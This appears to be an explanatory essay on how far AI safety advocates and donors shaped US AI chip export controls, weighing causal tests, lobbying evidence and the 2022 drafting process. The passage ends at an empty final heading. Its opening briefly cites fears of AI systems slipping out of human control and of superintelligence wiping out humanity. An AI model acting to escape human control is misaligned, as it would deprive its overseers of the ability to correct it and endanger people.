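# How much did AI safety advocates change US national-security policy on AI?

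## Who are the AI safety advocates, and which policies are they said to have shaped?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced computer chips to China. Officials and outside experts have sometimes gone further, with rules for very large AI training runs, limits on chip sales to third countries, and proposals for a government crash programme to build the most powerful AI before China does. Some critics, and some participants, attribute much of this to a fairly small group of researchers, donors and think tanks who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Others attribute it to hawks, who favour coercive measures to keep China behind the United States, and think the same policies would have come about without the safety advocates.

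An AI safety advocate is a person or organisation whose stated reason for working on AI policy is to prevent an AI catastrophe. The causes they fear include accidents, systems that slip out of human control, deliberate misuse (such as an engineered pandemic) and a war that grows out of an arms race. Much of the worry concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system at least as able as people across nearly all intellectual work.

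### The movement, its money and its institutions

Many of these advocates came to the subject through effective altruism, a loose movement whose members try to use evidence and careful argument to decide how their money or careers can help others most. According to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, an explainer from October 2026, the movement grew out of the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 argument that distance does not lessen the duty to save a life, and it took shape in the late 2000s and early 2010s around rating charities and pledging income to them. Its three main causes today are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, which includes AI. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, raised AI's priority within the movement. So did the rationalists, a related online community whose best-known writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky,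 has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

The largest funder of AI safety work is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), but the independence was partial. For most of its history, its people worked mainly as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). The couple has given over $4 billion through it, according to the announcement of the name change (Coefficient Giving, 2025), to causes including malaria, housing and farm animals as well as AI.

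In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* describes its purpose as "nonpartisan analysis and advice" on AI and other new technologies. The centre's funding for 2019 to 2025 later rose above $100 million, and CSET named Open Philanthropy as its main funder when it announced the increase. CSET is the clearest example of a safety-funded institution, meaning one funded largely by donors motivated by AI safety, whatever its own staff believe.

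Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had earlier run the US intelligence community's research agency. He then led policy on technology and national security in the Biden White House, at the Office of Science and Technology Policy and at the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president. In July 2022, according to RAND's *Jason Matheny* (2023), he became president of RAND, a large nonprofit research organisation that has advised the US government for decades. He still held the post in March 2026, when RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026) listed among its units a centre on AI and security and another on the geopolitics of AGI. Open Philanthropy also funded RAND. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico investigation of October 2023, reported grants of $5.5 million for work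 on risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity, both for Matheny to spend at his discretion. Open Philanthropy later added $2.5 million on the same terms.

### The policies in dispute

Developers need vast computing power to train and run advanced AI systems, and they get it from specialised chips that very few firms can make. Export controls are rules that forbid the sale of listed goods to listed countries or companies, or require a licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most US export controls on chips. According to Woodhouse's *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*, the reasoning behind the chip controls was that enough of the best American chips would let China rival American AI research and would directly strengthen its military. BIS can also act much faster than it could by publishing a rule. According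 to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, a private letter from the bureau in June 2026 restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, and the model was offline within days of its launch.

Three groups of policy are in dispute:

- Chip export controls: the rules that BIS issued on 7 October 2022, and later revised, to keep advanced AI chips, and the tools for making advanced chips, out of China.
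- Wider compute restrictions: measures and proposals that use computing power as a handle on AI beyond China as well, such as reports to the government on very large training runs, or limits on how many chips other countries may buy.
- AGI Manhattan Project proposals: calls for a large government programme to reach AGI before China, on the model of the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb.

Critics have attacked safety advocates over these policies from opposite sides. In the socialist magazine Jacobin, Jacob Davis's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) charged that longtermists were "key players" in the October 2022 controls. By September 2026, senior voices in the Trump administration had begun attacking effective altruism, according to Scribner (2026), *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo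 eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, reported that the administration portrayed it as a cultish, doom-minded movement that threatens American leadership over China. Both charges could be true, since the same donors might fund work that tightens chip sales and work that slows AI companies at home. But neither charge can be established without first defining who belongs to the group.

### Four tests of membership

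Whether someone counts as an AI safety advocate often depends on whether one looks at their stated reasons, who pays them, where they have worked, or whose arguments they use.

Stated motive is the narrowest test of who counts as an AI safety advocate, and the one that fits the definition, but people have reasons to keep quiet about their motives. Sam Bankman-Fried, once among the most visible donors to effective altruism, is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud, and the White House now uses the movement's name as an insult. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says he is not part of the movement. He once shared a home with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, who is now married to Amodei's sister. These ties don't prove what Amodei's motives are, so the test has to rely on what he says about them.

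Funding is better documented, with sums and dates, but using it to identify advocates includes far more people and reveals less about their views. It would count everyone on CSET's founding team, which Open Philanthropy's staff described when they made the grant. The team included Helen Toner, who came from Open Philanthropy, as well as a former CIA analyst of Chinese technology, a former chief judge of the military appeals court and a former Pentagon cyber official. A spokesman told Politico that Open Philanthropy funds many grantees who do not particularly share its concern about catastrophe, and CSET and RAND both say that funders have no say in their findings. All three organizations have an interest in making these claims, though the variety of CSET's founding team is consistent with them.

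The funder's purpose also complicates the money test. Open Philanthropy's grant notice, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, says that national-security policymakers were often too focused on technological superiority, and warns that the "single-minded pursuit" of it could make accidents and arms races much worse. If a CSET analyst then wrote a paper that helped the United States pull further ahead of China, the money test would count it as the safety movement's work, even though Open Philanthropy had funded CSET partly to caution against that way of thinking. Open Philanthropy listed premature regulation of AI among the risks of the grant, but not the possibility that CSET might intensify the rivalry with China.

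A career test counts people who have moved between the movement, its institutions and government. Matheny meets it, as do fellows placed in Congress and federal agencies with Open Philanthropy's money. But Matheny's career is as much a product of the intelligence community as of effective altruism, and a list of his jobs can't show which of the two shaped his advice. Applied loosely, the test includes almost anyone. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the Stanford Review, a partisan student paper, ties one campaigner to the movement through an account on its forum, a 2016 conference talk and a past job, and another partly through a political donation that resembled Anthropic's. The article is presented as an investigation, but it is better evidence of whom critics count as part of the movement than of who belongs to it.

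The broadest definition of an AI safety advocate, anyone who uses the movement's arguments, includes people whom nobody would call advocates. Senator Mitt Romney would qualify because he spoke of "the fright that exists in my soul" after hearing a RAND researcher and others testify on AI and catastrophe. His remark does show that the arguments had reached him.

### The case of Eric Schmidt

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, is the most useful example of someone the tests disagree about. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018 and which reported in 2021. Whether he counts as a safety advocate or a hawk largely determines which group gets credit for the commission's work, though Matheny also sat on it.

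Davis had named Schmidt as a leading longtermist, and in 2023 members of the Effective Altruism Forum debated this in a thread that used his headline, *Longtermists are pushing a new cold war with China*. One commenter objected that Schmidt had never endorsed longtermist views and seemed to see AI as others once saw the nuclear bomb, as a dangerous technology that America should have before its rivals. A defender of Davis answered that Schmidt had recently been vocal about the existential risk from AI. The defender also said that Schmidt had helped fund the congressional campaign of Carrick Flynn, an avowed longtermist, through a political committee that Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried also supported, and that his philanthropy, Schmidt Futures, funded various effective altruist organisations. The objector replied that Schmidt's gift to the committee seemed aimed at defeating Donald Trump, that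 Flynn had campaigned mostly on pandemics, and that such organisations probably got under 1% of their funding from Schmidt, though this figure was a guess and nobody produced accounts to support it.

Schmidt's career offers little support for Davis's side. A commenter who estimated that there were fewer than 500 longtermist researchers worldwide had yet to meet one who reported an extended conversation with Schmidt, although some Schmidt Futures staff had apparently attended a movement conference in 2022 to look for projects to fund. The same commenter distinguished the staff from the institution, and the institution from Schmidt. Evidence from outside the thread suggests a parallel operation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist and a critic of both networks, told Politico that Open Philanthropy was running "the same playbook" as Schmidt, a comparison that makes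 little sense if Schmidt was already part of its network. Another forum post, *More tech people are seeing China as a threat*, includes Schmidt and the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind among technology leaders who have taken a very hawkish line on China.

So Schmidt passes only the argument test, and he passes it because he talks about extinction. One commenter objected to this reasoning, which they restated as saying that the vast majority of longtermists focus on existential risk from AI, so people who focus on that risk, including Schmidt, are longtermists. The commenter compared this to arguing that because squares are rectangles, a rectangle called Eric Schmidt must be a square. Even if most longtermists focus on AI risk, most people who focus on it may not be longtermists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 500 longtermists, 400 of whom work on AI risk, and that 10,000 people,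 including those 400, have publicly voiced fear of extinction from AI. Then 80% of longtermists focus on AI risk, but only 4% of the people who voice the fear are longtermists. Other participants added that people need not be longtermists to worry about extinction, since a fair chance of it within their own lifetimes is reason enough.

One commenter replied that membership may be the wrong thing to ask about. If influential people do harmful things in the name of AI risk, the commenter argued, that should still count as evidence that longtermism tends to do harm in practice, and as stronger evidence the more influence one thinks the movement has had. Another had already complained that calling such people outsiders is too convenient, because so many organisations with longtermist beginnings have ended up competing in the AI race.

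A movement can change policy through people who never joined it, and counting only members would miss that influence. But attributing Schmidt's actions to the movement requires showing that his view of AI came from it. Another commenter agreed that such influence happens in general but found it implausible in his case, because he was in technology long before the movement existed. The link is much easier to make for Matheny, whose career runs through the movement's own institutions, as participants in the thread also noticed.

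### Credit and blame

People inside the movement sometimes claim credit for its influence. Coefficient Giving says that from 2015 it "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". In Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at an effective altruism conference, credits the pioneers of AI safety with the fact that anyone takes the issue very seriously today. Davis also attributes influence to the advocates, but blames them for the result. Both the credit and the blame depend on the advocates' counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them.

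Neither quotation shows whether safety advocates caused the controls. Brandes was talking about public concern, which does not necessarily lead to a BIS rule. "Key players" can describe people whose absence would have changed nothing, and Davis himself notes that many commentators attribute the controls to protectionist and anti-China forces in Washington. One participant in *Longtermists are pushing a new cold war with China* agreed that CSET had been a major contributor to the controls, and added that whether this was good or bad depends on one's view of the risk from AI. People's views of that risk affect whether they praise or criticize CSET for its influence, but they are not evidence of how much influence it had. Anyone who tells donors that CSET's work was decisive cannot consistently tell critics that the controls were coming anyway.

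## What would it take to show that a policy depended on them?

The usual way to measure an actor's counterfactual impact is the but-for test, which courts apply in injury cases. Under this test, an outcome depended on the actor if it would not have happened without them, with the rest of history left unchanged. The American philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on this idea in *Causation* (1973), starting from David Hume's remark that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed".

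Lewis made the test precise by comparing possible worlds. The claim that there would have been no chip controls without the safety advocates is true if some world that lacks both is more like ours than any world that lacks the advocates but has the controls. The closest world without a given event usually matches ours until just before that event. So testing whether an official's advice mattered in 2022 means removing only the advice and leaving his career, his employer's funding and everyone else's opinions as they were.

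Whether a policy depended on safety advocates can vary with what one imagines removing. Removing every safety donation since 2015 is a much larger change than removing a single memo, and its effects are hard to trace. Some of the same analysts would have found work at other think tanks, and some hawks would have lost research they relied on. Anyone who says that a policy depended on "the advocates" needs to say what they imagine removing.

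Lewis described another difficulty in *Causation as Influence* (2000). The smallest change that prevents an event often puts a near copy in its place. If Open Philanthropy had not paid for CSET, another donor might have paid for a very similar centre, and the test would then show that CSET made no difference. Lewis thought that people usually imagine the cause removed completely, with nothing like it in its place. That is the right reading for someone who wants to know whether CSET's research mattered, but a donor who wants to know what the grant achieved should count the replacement.

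### Overdetermination and preemption

If a policy would not have happened without someone, that person was among its causes. Failing this but-for test does not rule someone out as a cause, because people can cause things that would have happened anyway.

Suppose a committee of five needs three votes to pass a rule, and all five vote for it. The rule would still pass if any one member were removed, so by the but-for test no member caused it. This is overdetermination, which occurs when several causes were each enough for the outcome or, as here, when there were more causes than it needed. Lewis did not rely on symmetrical cases like this because he had no firm intuition about whether each factor is a cause or only the combination is.

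Lewis had no such doubt about preemption, in which one cause produces an outcome that a backup would otherwise have produced. Suppose a safety-minded official starts to draft a rule, and a hawkish colleague in another office, who had planned to write the same rule, hears of it and drops the plan. The cabinet secretary signs the draft. The colleague would have written the rule if the first official had not, yet the first official plainly caused it. Lewis reached this verdict by tracing each step from cause to effect. Once the colleague had dropped the plan, the secretary's signature depended on the draft, and the draft depended on the first official.

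A backup cause that keeps going is a harder case. In *Causation as Influence*, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Billy's rock is in the air the whole time, so whether the bottle breaks doesn't depend on Suzy at any step. The equivalent in government is a second draft of a policy that reaches the secretary the day after the first is signed.

Lawyers face the same problem when two fires merge and burn down a house. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test for such cases in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). Under this test, a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS), meaning a group of conditions that together are enough for the outcome but would not be enough if that element were removed. Any three of the five committee votes form such a group, and each vote is necessary within it, so all five votes are causes.

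Preemption still needs separate treatment. Neyers (2004), in *Loss of a Chance et al*, a message to a discussion list for lawyers, pointed out that a poisoner is not a cause under the NESS test if someone shoots the victim before the poison takes effect. Before applying the test, one must decide whether the causes overlapped or one cut the other off, and only a detailed history of who did what and when can settle that.

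Most legal scholars think Wright's account improves on the earlier standard work by H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, according to Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*. But Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, warned that loosening the but-for test for cases with many causes could lead courts to find causation where the conduct was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. A similar worry applies to policymaking in Washington. If 20 offices, committees and think tanks backed a rule and ten would have been enough, each of the 20 is a cause under the NESS test, however little it did. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, distinguished who caused a harm from who is responsible for it. Dividing the credit takes further tools, such as Shapley values and degrees of responsibility.

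A hawk who says the controls were coming anyway and a critic who says safety advocates caused them may both be right, because advocates can cause a policy that would have been adopted without them.

### Whether, when, how broad and in what form

Lewis also saw that "would it have happened anyway?" is too crude a question because it ignores timing. Ned Kelly, the Australian outlaw, was hanged, but he would have died eventually without the hanging. If timing didn't matter, nothing would ever cause a death. Similarly, if the United States was bound to restrict chip sales to China by 2040, a but-for test with no date would imply that nobody's work in 2022 mattered.

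Lewis's remedy in *Causation as Influence* was to look at how and when an event happens as well as whether it does. For government policy it helps to divide the "how" in two, which leaves four questions:

- Whether: would the United States have adopted any policy of this kind by a stated date?
- When: how much sooner or later did it come because of the advocates?
- How broad: would it have covered fewer countries, companies and kinds of chip, or more?
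- In what form: would officials have pursued the same aim by other means, such as tariffs, or a blacklist of companies in place of limits on a chip's performance?

An advocate might have no effect on one of these and a large effect on another. Lewis counted causes that delay an event as well as those that hasten it, and causes that narrow a policy should count too. If safety advocates talked officials out of a broader ban, that was influence, though critics of the ban and critics of the advocates would both probably overlook it.

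By his definition, one event influences another if a substantial range of changes to the first, none too far from what actually happened, would have produced corresponding changes in the second. In his example, a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" at the same moment to soldiers who obey the higher rank. The soldiers would still have advanced if either officer had stayed silent. But if the major had shouted "Retreat!" they would have retreated, whereas a different order from the sergeant would have made no difference. For a think tank and a national security adviser who both recommended chip controls, the useful question is what would have happened if one of them had recommended something else.

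Influence in this sense comes in degrees. Lewis accepted that nearly everything has a little of it, since even a distant planet's gravity slightly alters the path of Suzy's rock, but he was content to ignore negligible differences. Anyone judging influence on policy has to choose a threshold, and a think tank that got one definition reworded should fall below it.

The definition misses some causes. Lewis took an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a neuroscientist will step in if Jones is about to do anything other than what she wants, but never has to. No change in Jones's initial state of mind would change what he does, so by the definition it has no influence on his action. Lewis had to go back to tracing the steps between the two to count it as a cause. Jovanovic (2025), in *Frankfurt-Style Counterexamples to Influence Theory of Causation*, uses cases of this type against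 the theory. The advocates would be in Jones's position if a cabinet member would have overruled any soft recommendation but never received one.

Lewis confined both accounts to a world without chance, where each set of circumstances allows only one result. Nobody can claim that policymaking in Washington works this way, so in practice the four questions call for probabilities. To illustrate timing with invented numbers, suppose officials adopted a policy at the end of 2022 with the advocates' help, and that without them it would have had a 25% chance of adoption in each year from 2023. The chance of no adoption after four years would be 0.75⁴, or about 32%. The policy would therefore have had a 68% chance of existing by the end of 2026, and a 90% chance by the end of 2030. The expected wait would be one divided by the yearly chance, or four years.

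On these numbers a hawk could fairly say that the policy was likely to come anyway, and the advocates could fairly say that they brought it forward by four years on average. If each adoption falls at the end of a year, then about 2.7 of the four years from 2023 to 2026 would on average have passed without the policy. Advocacy can therefore matter a great deal for timing and little for eventual occurrence. The result depends heavily on the yearly chance, which nobody can observe:

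| Yearly chance without the advocates | Chance of adoption by the end of 2026 | Expected wait | Average years without the policy, 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 10 years | 3.4 |
| 25% | 68% | 4 years | 2.7 |
| 50% | 94% | 2 years | 1.9 |

Assuming the same chance every year is also a simplification. The chance would jump after a shock, such as a crisis over Taiwan or a striking new AI model, and fall if a president wanted a trade deal with China. The value of four years also depends on the policy. Four years could be most of the value of a rule meant to keep a rival behind while AI improves quickly.

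### Tracing a policy to its sources

To estimate any of this, researchers have to work from drafts, emails, calendars and interviews. Political scientists use process tracing, following a decision back step by step and checking at each step for the evidence they would expect if a given explanation were true. Stephen Van Evera, an American political scientist, sorted these checks by how much they can prove. A true explanation has to pass a hoop test, so failing one is very damaging, while passing means little. Passing a smoking-gun test is close to proof, but an explanation that fails one is barely weakened.

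Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an analyst starts at even odds that a think tank's paper shaped a rule. The paper could have done so only if it reached the drafters before they settled the text, so checking whether it did is a hoop test. Allowing for mistakes in the record, the analyst expects to find that it did 95% of the time if the paper shaped the rule and, since papers circulate widely, 50% of the time if it did not. Passing the test raises the probability that the paper shaped the rule from 50% to about 66%, and failing lowers it to about 9%.

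A smoking gun might be an internal memo in which a drafter takes an unusual chip threshold from the paper and cites it. Such a memo might turn up 20% of the time if the explanation is true and 1% if it is false. Starting from a probability of 50%, finding one raises it to about 95%, while failing to find one lowers it only to about 45%. The evidence has to be distinctive. A rule restricting advanced chips is weak evidence that a paper proposing such restrictions influenced it, because many hawks proposed them too.

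Process tracing is better at showing that someone was a cause of a policy than at showing that nobody else would have done the same. To show the latter, an analyst needs evidence of what would have happened without that person, such as rival drafts in other offices or bills waiting in Congress. Lewis thought historians mostly avoid this problem by following chains of causes, because over any long interval the alternatives become too speculative to know much about.

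John Kingdon, who studied how issues reach the top of the American government's agenda, described three largely separate streams: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists develop, and politics, such as elections and changes in the public mood. Occasionally a policy window opens and someone joins the three, which gives advocates their chance. Windows close quickly, so the proposals that succeed are usually ones that specialists had already prepared. If Kingdon is right, outside experts will often affect a policy's form and breadth more than whether it exists, because they rarely open the window. Preemption will also be common, since several groups may have proposals ready that would have served instead.

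Two political scientists have explained why lobbying influence is hard to measure even with good records. Andreas Dür, writing about the European Union, compared process tracing with two other methods. One asks participants who was influential, which measures reputation. The other compares what each group wanted with what it got, which can mistake luck for influence. For example, a group that favours chip controls will appear powerful in any year when hawks secure them. Dür also noted that measurement is harder because groups act through many channels, face opposing lobbyists, and can have influence at different stages. David Lowery examined why scholars often fail to find the strong influence that journalists and the public assume. The influence may be weak, or researchers may be looking at the wrong stage or using too crude a measure, so a null result is hard to interpret.

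### A large study of lobbying in Washington

In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) chose their cases at random to avoid starting from a famous success and looking for the people behind it, as much writing about influence does. They drew a sample of organisations from federal lobbying reports, weighted towards the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the issue he or she had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to the retirement age of airline pilots. Between 1999 and 2002 the team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. They identified 2,221 leading advocates and 214 sides, meaning sets of people who wanted the same result whether or not they worked together. They then followed each issue for about four years.

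Policy had not changed on nearly seven in ten issues after two years, or on about six in ten after four. When it did change, the change was more often large than modest. The team found that a group's lobbying budget, campaign donations, membership and other resources were poor predictors of whether it won, with no correlation reaching 0.10. One reason is that wealthy groups tend to face other wealthy groups, and only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance between the sides. The side seeking change had the advantage on 12 of those issues and won some change on five. The side defending existing policy had the advantage on the other seven and kept the policy on six.

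The role of the president and his officials was much clearer. In the team's statistical model, with other factors at typical values, existing policy had an 88% chance of surviving two years if the administration was not pushing to change it, and a 29% chance if it was. About 41% of the leading advocates were government officials, who lobbied alongside outsiders.

For sides seeking change, a large advantage in resources over their opponents raised the chance of success after two years from 17% to 32%, but the team found no significant effect after four. That would fit resources speeding up a change without affecting whether it eventually happens, but it could also be noise in a fairly small sample.

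These findings give a reason to doubt that AI safety advocates' donations alone could move national policy. But the study also suggests that policy change depends on allies inside the administration, and some people from safety-funded institutions became officials. That makes it harder to attribute a policy to the advocates, because an administration that wants a change is likely to make it with or without any particular adviser.

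The study has limits for this purpose. It probably undercounted issues that agencies settle without Congress, as the team acknowledged, and BIS issues chip controls that way. Think tanks and foundations made up only 6% of the interest groups, and few of them appeared on more than one or two issues. A review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted that money still helps groups take part in policy fights, even if it doesn't buy victory. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) compared the results with work by the political scientist Martin Gilens, who found that the positions of the most entrenched interest groups do affect which policies the government adopts. Both findings can be true, because total spending on each side can cancel out while a few groups at the top still influence policy.

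The data are also more than 20 years old. In a later conference abstract, *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues proposed going back to the 98 issues to see whether the winners were still the winners and whether the findings still held.

### Biases in the evidence

Officials draft export controls in private, often with classified intelligence, while think tanks publish their work. A researcher who relies on public documents will find many papers by CSET and few memos by Pentagon hawks, and will tend to overrate the influence of those who publish. Secrecy also weakens smoking-gun tests, since the absence of a revealing memo means little when most memos are secret. But the researcher could also underrate advocates' influence if an adviser's most important contribution was a conversation that left no record.

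Participants have reasons to slant their accounts. Someone raising money from safety donors gains by claiming credit for a policy, but gains by denying it when testifying to a hostile committee. Officials like to present decisions as their own. The most useful statements go against the speaker's interest, such as a hawk crediting a safety-minded colleague, or a grantee telling a donor that the policy would have happened anyway. The date of a statement also matters, because claiming to have shaped the controls was less risky in 2022 than after the White House turned against effective altruism.

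Hindsight biases everyone who studies a past policy decision. Once a rule exists, the steps towards it look inevitable, which makes it seem that no one in particular mattered. The memo that recommended it also looks decisive, because people forget the many memos that recommended something else. One way to reduce these biases is to examine forecasts, drafts and arguments from before the decision, including those for policies that officials never adopted.

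Critics also tend to infer control from funding. Grants such as Open Philanthropy's to RAND show that a funder gave people the time and standing to be heard, but not what those people would have argued without the money. Funders usually choose people who already agree with them, or whose work they already value, so a grantee's views can match the funder's without the grant having changed them. The evidence would be stronger if a grantee's position shifted after the grant, or if officials used research that the funder had commissioned.

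## What did people from safety-funded institutions do in the making of the October 2022 chip controls?

CSET planned to spend its first two years on AI and advanced computing, and by the end of 2019 one of its researchers was writing about how to keep China from making advanced chips. Several people from CSET joined the Biden White House in 2021 and worked on the rule that BIS issued on 7 October 2022. Their earlier papers show what they wanted, but their work in office is harder to establish because most of the evidence comes from interviews with them and their colleagues.

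### What CSET's researchers recommended

Chips become faster and cheaper to run as their transistors shrink, and only a few companies make the machines that can produce the smallest ones. In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, Saif Khan (2019) identified photolithography tools, which use light to print circuits on silicon, as the best target for controls. Only Dutch and Japanese companies made the photolithography tools needed for chips with features of 45 nanometres or less. Khan argued that if the United States, the Netherlands and Japan all withheld their advanced chipmaking equipment, Chinese factories would eventually be unable to make chips more advanced than 90 nanometres. Leading AI chips were typically 16 nanometres or smaller, so China would have to import them.

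Exporters already needed licences to sell these tools to China, but governments often granted them. Khan suggested that governments could refuse most or all applications. Officials call this a presumption of denial, and the United States already applied it to the Chinese company Huawei. He cautioned that equipment makers would lose revenue, at least at first, and might move operations to countries without controls, as had happened with satellites. China could also retaliate.

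Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, went further and recommended that the three governments stop granting the licences. They estimated that this would cut China's share of world chipmaking capacity from 15.2% to 10.6%, or from 3% to 0.2% if more advanced capacity is given more weight. But they wrote that the democracies "should export chips to China for peaceful commercial purposes" and refuse only the military and the surveillance apparatus. Cutting off everyone would give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Chinese factories. As long as those companies relied on imports, the democracies could decide which of them got advanced chips.

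The other papers mostly support this approach. *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020) proposed ten ways for the United States to work with allies on AI. Tarun Chhabra was one of its five authors. One proposal was to coordinate export controls on parts of the supply chain to keep China dependent on imported AI chips. The other nine included screening foreign investment, pooling data and setting standards for testing AI.

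Khan and Alexander Mann explained in CSET's *AI Chips* that they focused on hardware because governments cannot effectively control general-purpose software, data and algorithms. In *Why AI Chips Matter*, Khan (2020) claimed that a concerted effort to limit China's access to chip technologies could keep it from producing state-of-the-art AI chips for at least a decade. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, warned of substantial security risks if democracies lost their lead in AI, but also cautioned that export controls are complicated and require balancing competing interests. In January 2021, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021) still listed the security benefits of China's dependence on imported chips among the aims of policy.

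Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cyber operations, wrote an article for *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020 arguing that American policymakers should shift their focus from data to computing power. He recalled the article in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025.

A September 2025 investigation by The Wire China credits Buchanan, Chhabra and Khan with reports that called on the United States and its allies to tighten control over chips and chipmaking equipment. That is a fair summary on equipment, but on chips, Khan and Flynn wanted to restrict particular users in China and keep selling to the rest.

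### Inside the White House

Two accounts cover the drafting in detail. The Wire China interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials from the Biden and both Trump administrations, many of them anonymously. A Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of Biden's China policy (2026) draws on interviews with 33 former Biden officials. The two accounts overlap, since The Wire China quotes Chris McGuire, one of the drafters, and the Carnegie study thanks him and Chhabra for their support. According to the Carnegie study, interviewees' claims, including possible "self-aggrandizements", were checked against reporting from the time. The study also thanks Wally Adeyemo, the deputy treasury secretary, whose department resisted the drafters, so its account does not come from one side alone.

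Chhabra joined Matheny at the National Security Council (NSC), as senior director for technology and national security. Khan joined too, as did McGuire, a State Department official who had directed research at the NSCAI. According to The Wire China, they and their colleagues had instructions to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment as early as the presidential transition, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, backed them.

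The CSET papers had concentrated on chipmaking equipment, but officials extended the plan to AI chips themselves. They also planned to stop companies in other countries from supplying China by using the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology. The plan to use that rule was in place by the end of 2021. Two people told The Wire China that Sullivan asked at a Christmas party that year why, if the United States was planning to do this to China, it would not do the same to Russia, which was then massing troops on Ukraine's border.

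The officials' belief about computing power probably explains the extension. The Carnegie study reports that the team assumed AI capabilities would rise exponentially with computing power, so small restrictions imposed early would have large effects later. Buchanan traces his conviction to 2020, when Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic published research on scaling laws, which describe how AI systems improve as developers use more computing power to train them. OpenAI's release of GPT-3 that year strengthened that conviction. Officials also concluded that enough older chips, used together, would soon match the computing power of newer ones, so keeping China two generations behind would no longer suffice. These beliefs make it hard to defend selling China AI chips for commercial use, as Khan and Flynn had proposed, because developers use the same chips to train powerful models.

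In the summer of 2021 the Principals Committee, the NSC's cabinet-level body, approved the team's approach in an internal strategy paper. McGuire and Chhabra worked with the NSC's international economics staff to identify where China was most dependent and which legal powers the government could use. An initial plan was ready by late 2021, but the two accounts differ somewhat on what happened next. The Wire China says Biden had signed off by early 2022 and talks with Japan and the Netherlands were moving slowly, while the Carnegie study attributes the delay to high-level deliberation and industry lobbying. Both could be right if Biden approved the policy in principle and his departments kept arguing about how far it should go.

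The agencies agreed that some controls were needed but disagreed about how far to go. The NSC, the Pentagon and the State and Energy departments wanted to go further than the Treasury, the US Trade Representative and the Commerce Department, which would have to issue the rule. Treasury officials doubted that the United States could slow China down for long, and preferred to keep China dependent on American technology, which would give Washington leverage. They thought a ban would push Beijing to build its own industry.

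Khan and Flynn had made nearly the same argument about chips in 2020, but they also called for a ban on chipmaking equipment, to stop China from building factories that would end its dependence on foreign chips. By 2022 Khan was working in the part of the White House that argued for the opposite, so the papers are a poor guide to what their authors argued for in office.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo shared the Treasury's view, according to the Carnegie study. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that Chhabra "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in" and that his team had stretched the existing law as far as it would go. This remark is better evidence of Chhabra's importance than his allies' accounts, because the official came from the department that wanted less extensive controls. Several other former officials called him a key architect of the policy.

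Biden eventually sided with the NSC, though he told his staff to keep the controls narrow. Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, and the military exercises China held afterwards made officials more eager to act. Later that month they privately told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that it would need licences to sell its two most powerful chips to China. Matheny had left for RAND in July. Alan Estevez, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, explained in October why the government had not waited for its allies: "We had the rule ready and we decided to execute it."

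Buchanan describes this as the work of a small group who acted before most people were paying attention to AI. Besides himself he names Chhabra, McGuire, Khan and Teddy Collins, and he credits Sullivan with hearing them out when the administration was preoccupied with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine. BIS issued the rule more than a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which supports his account of the timing. His claim about the group's importance is harder to check, because he belonged to it and is proud of the result. Still, he admits he did not get his way on how far and how fast to go, and he remembers a colleague telling him in a meeting that "Professor Buchanan" had worked out the theory but that they were dealing with practice.

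### What the rule forbade

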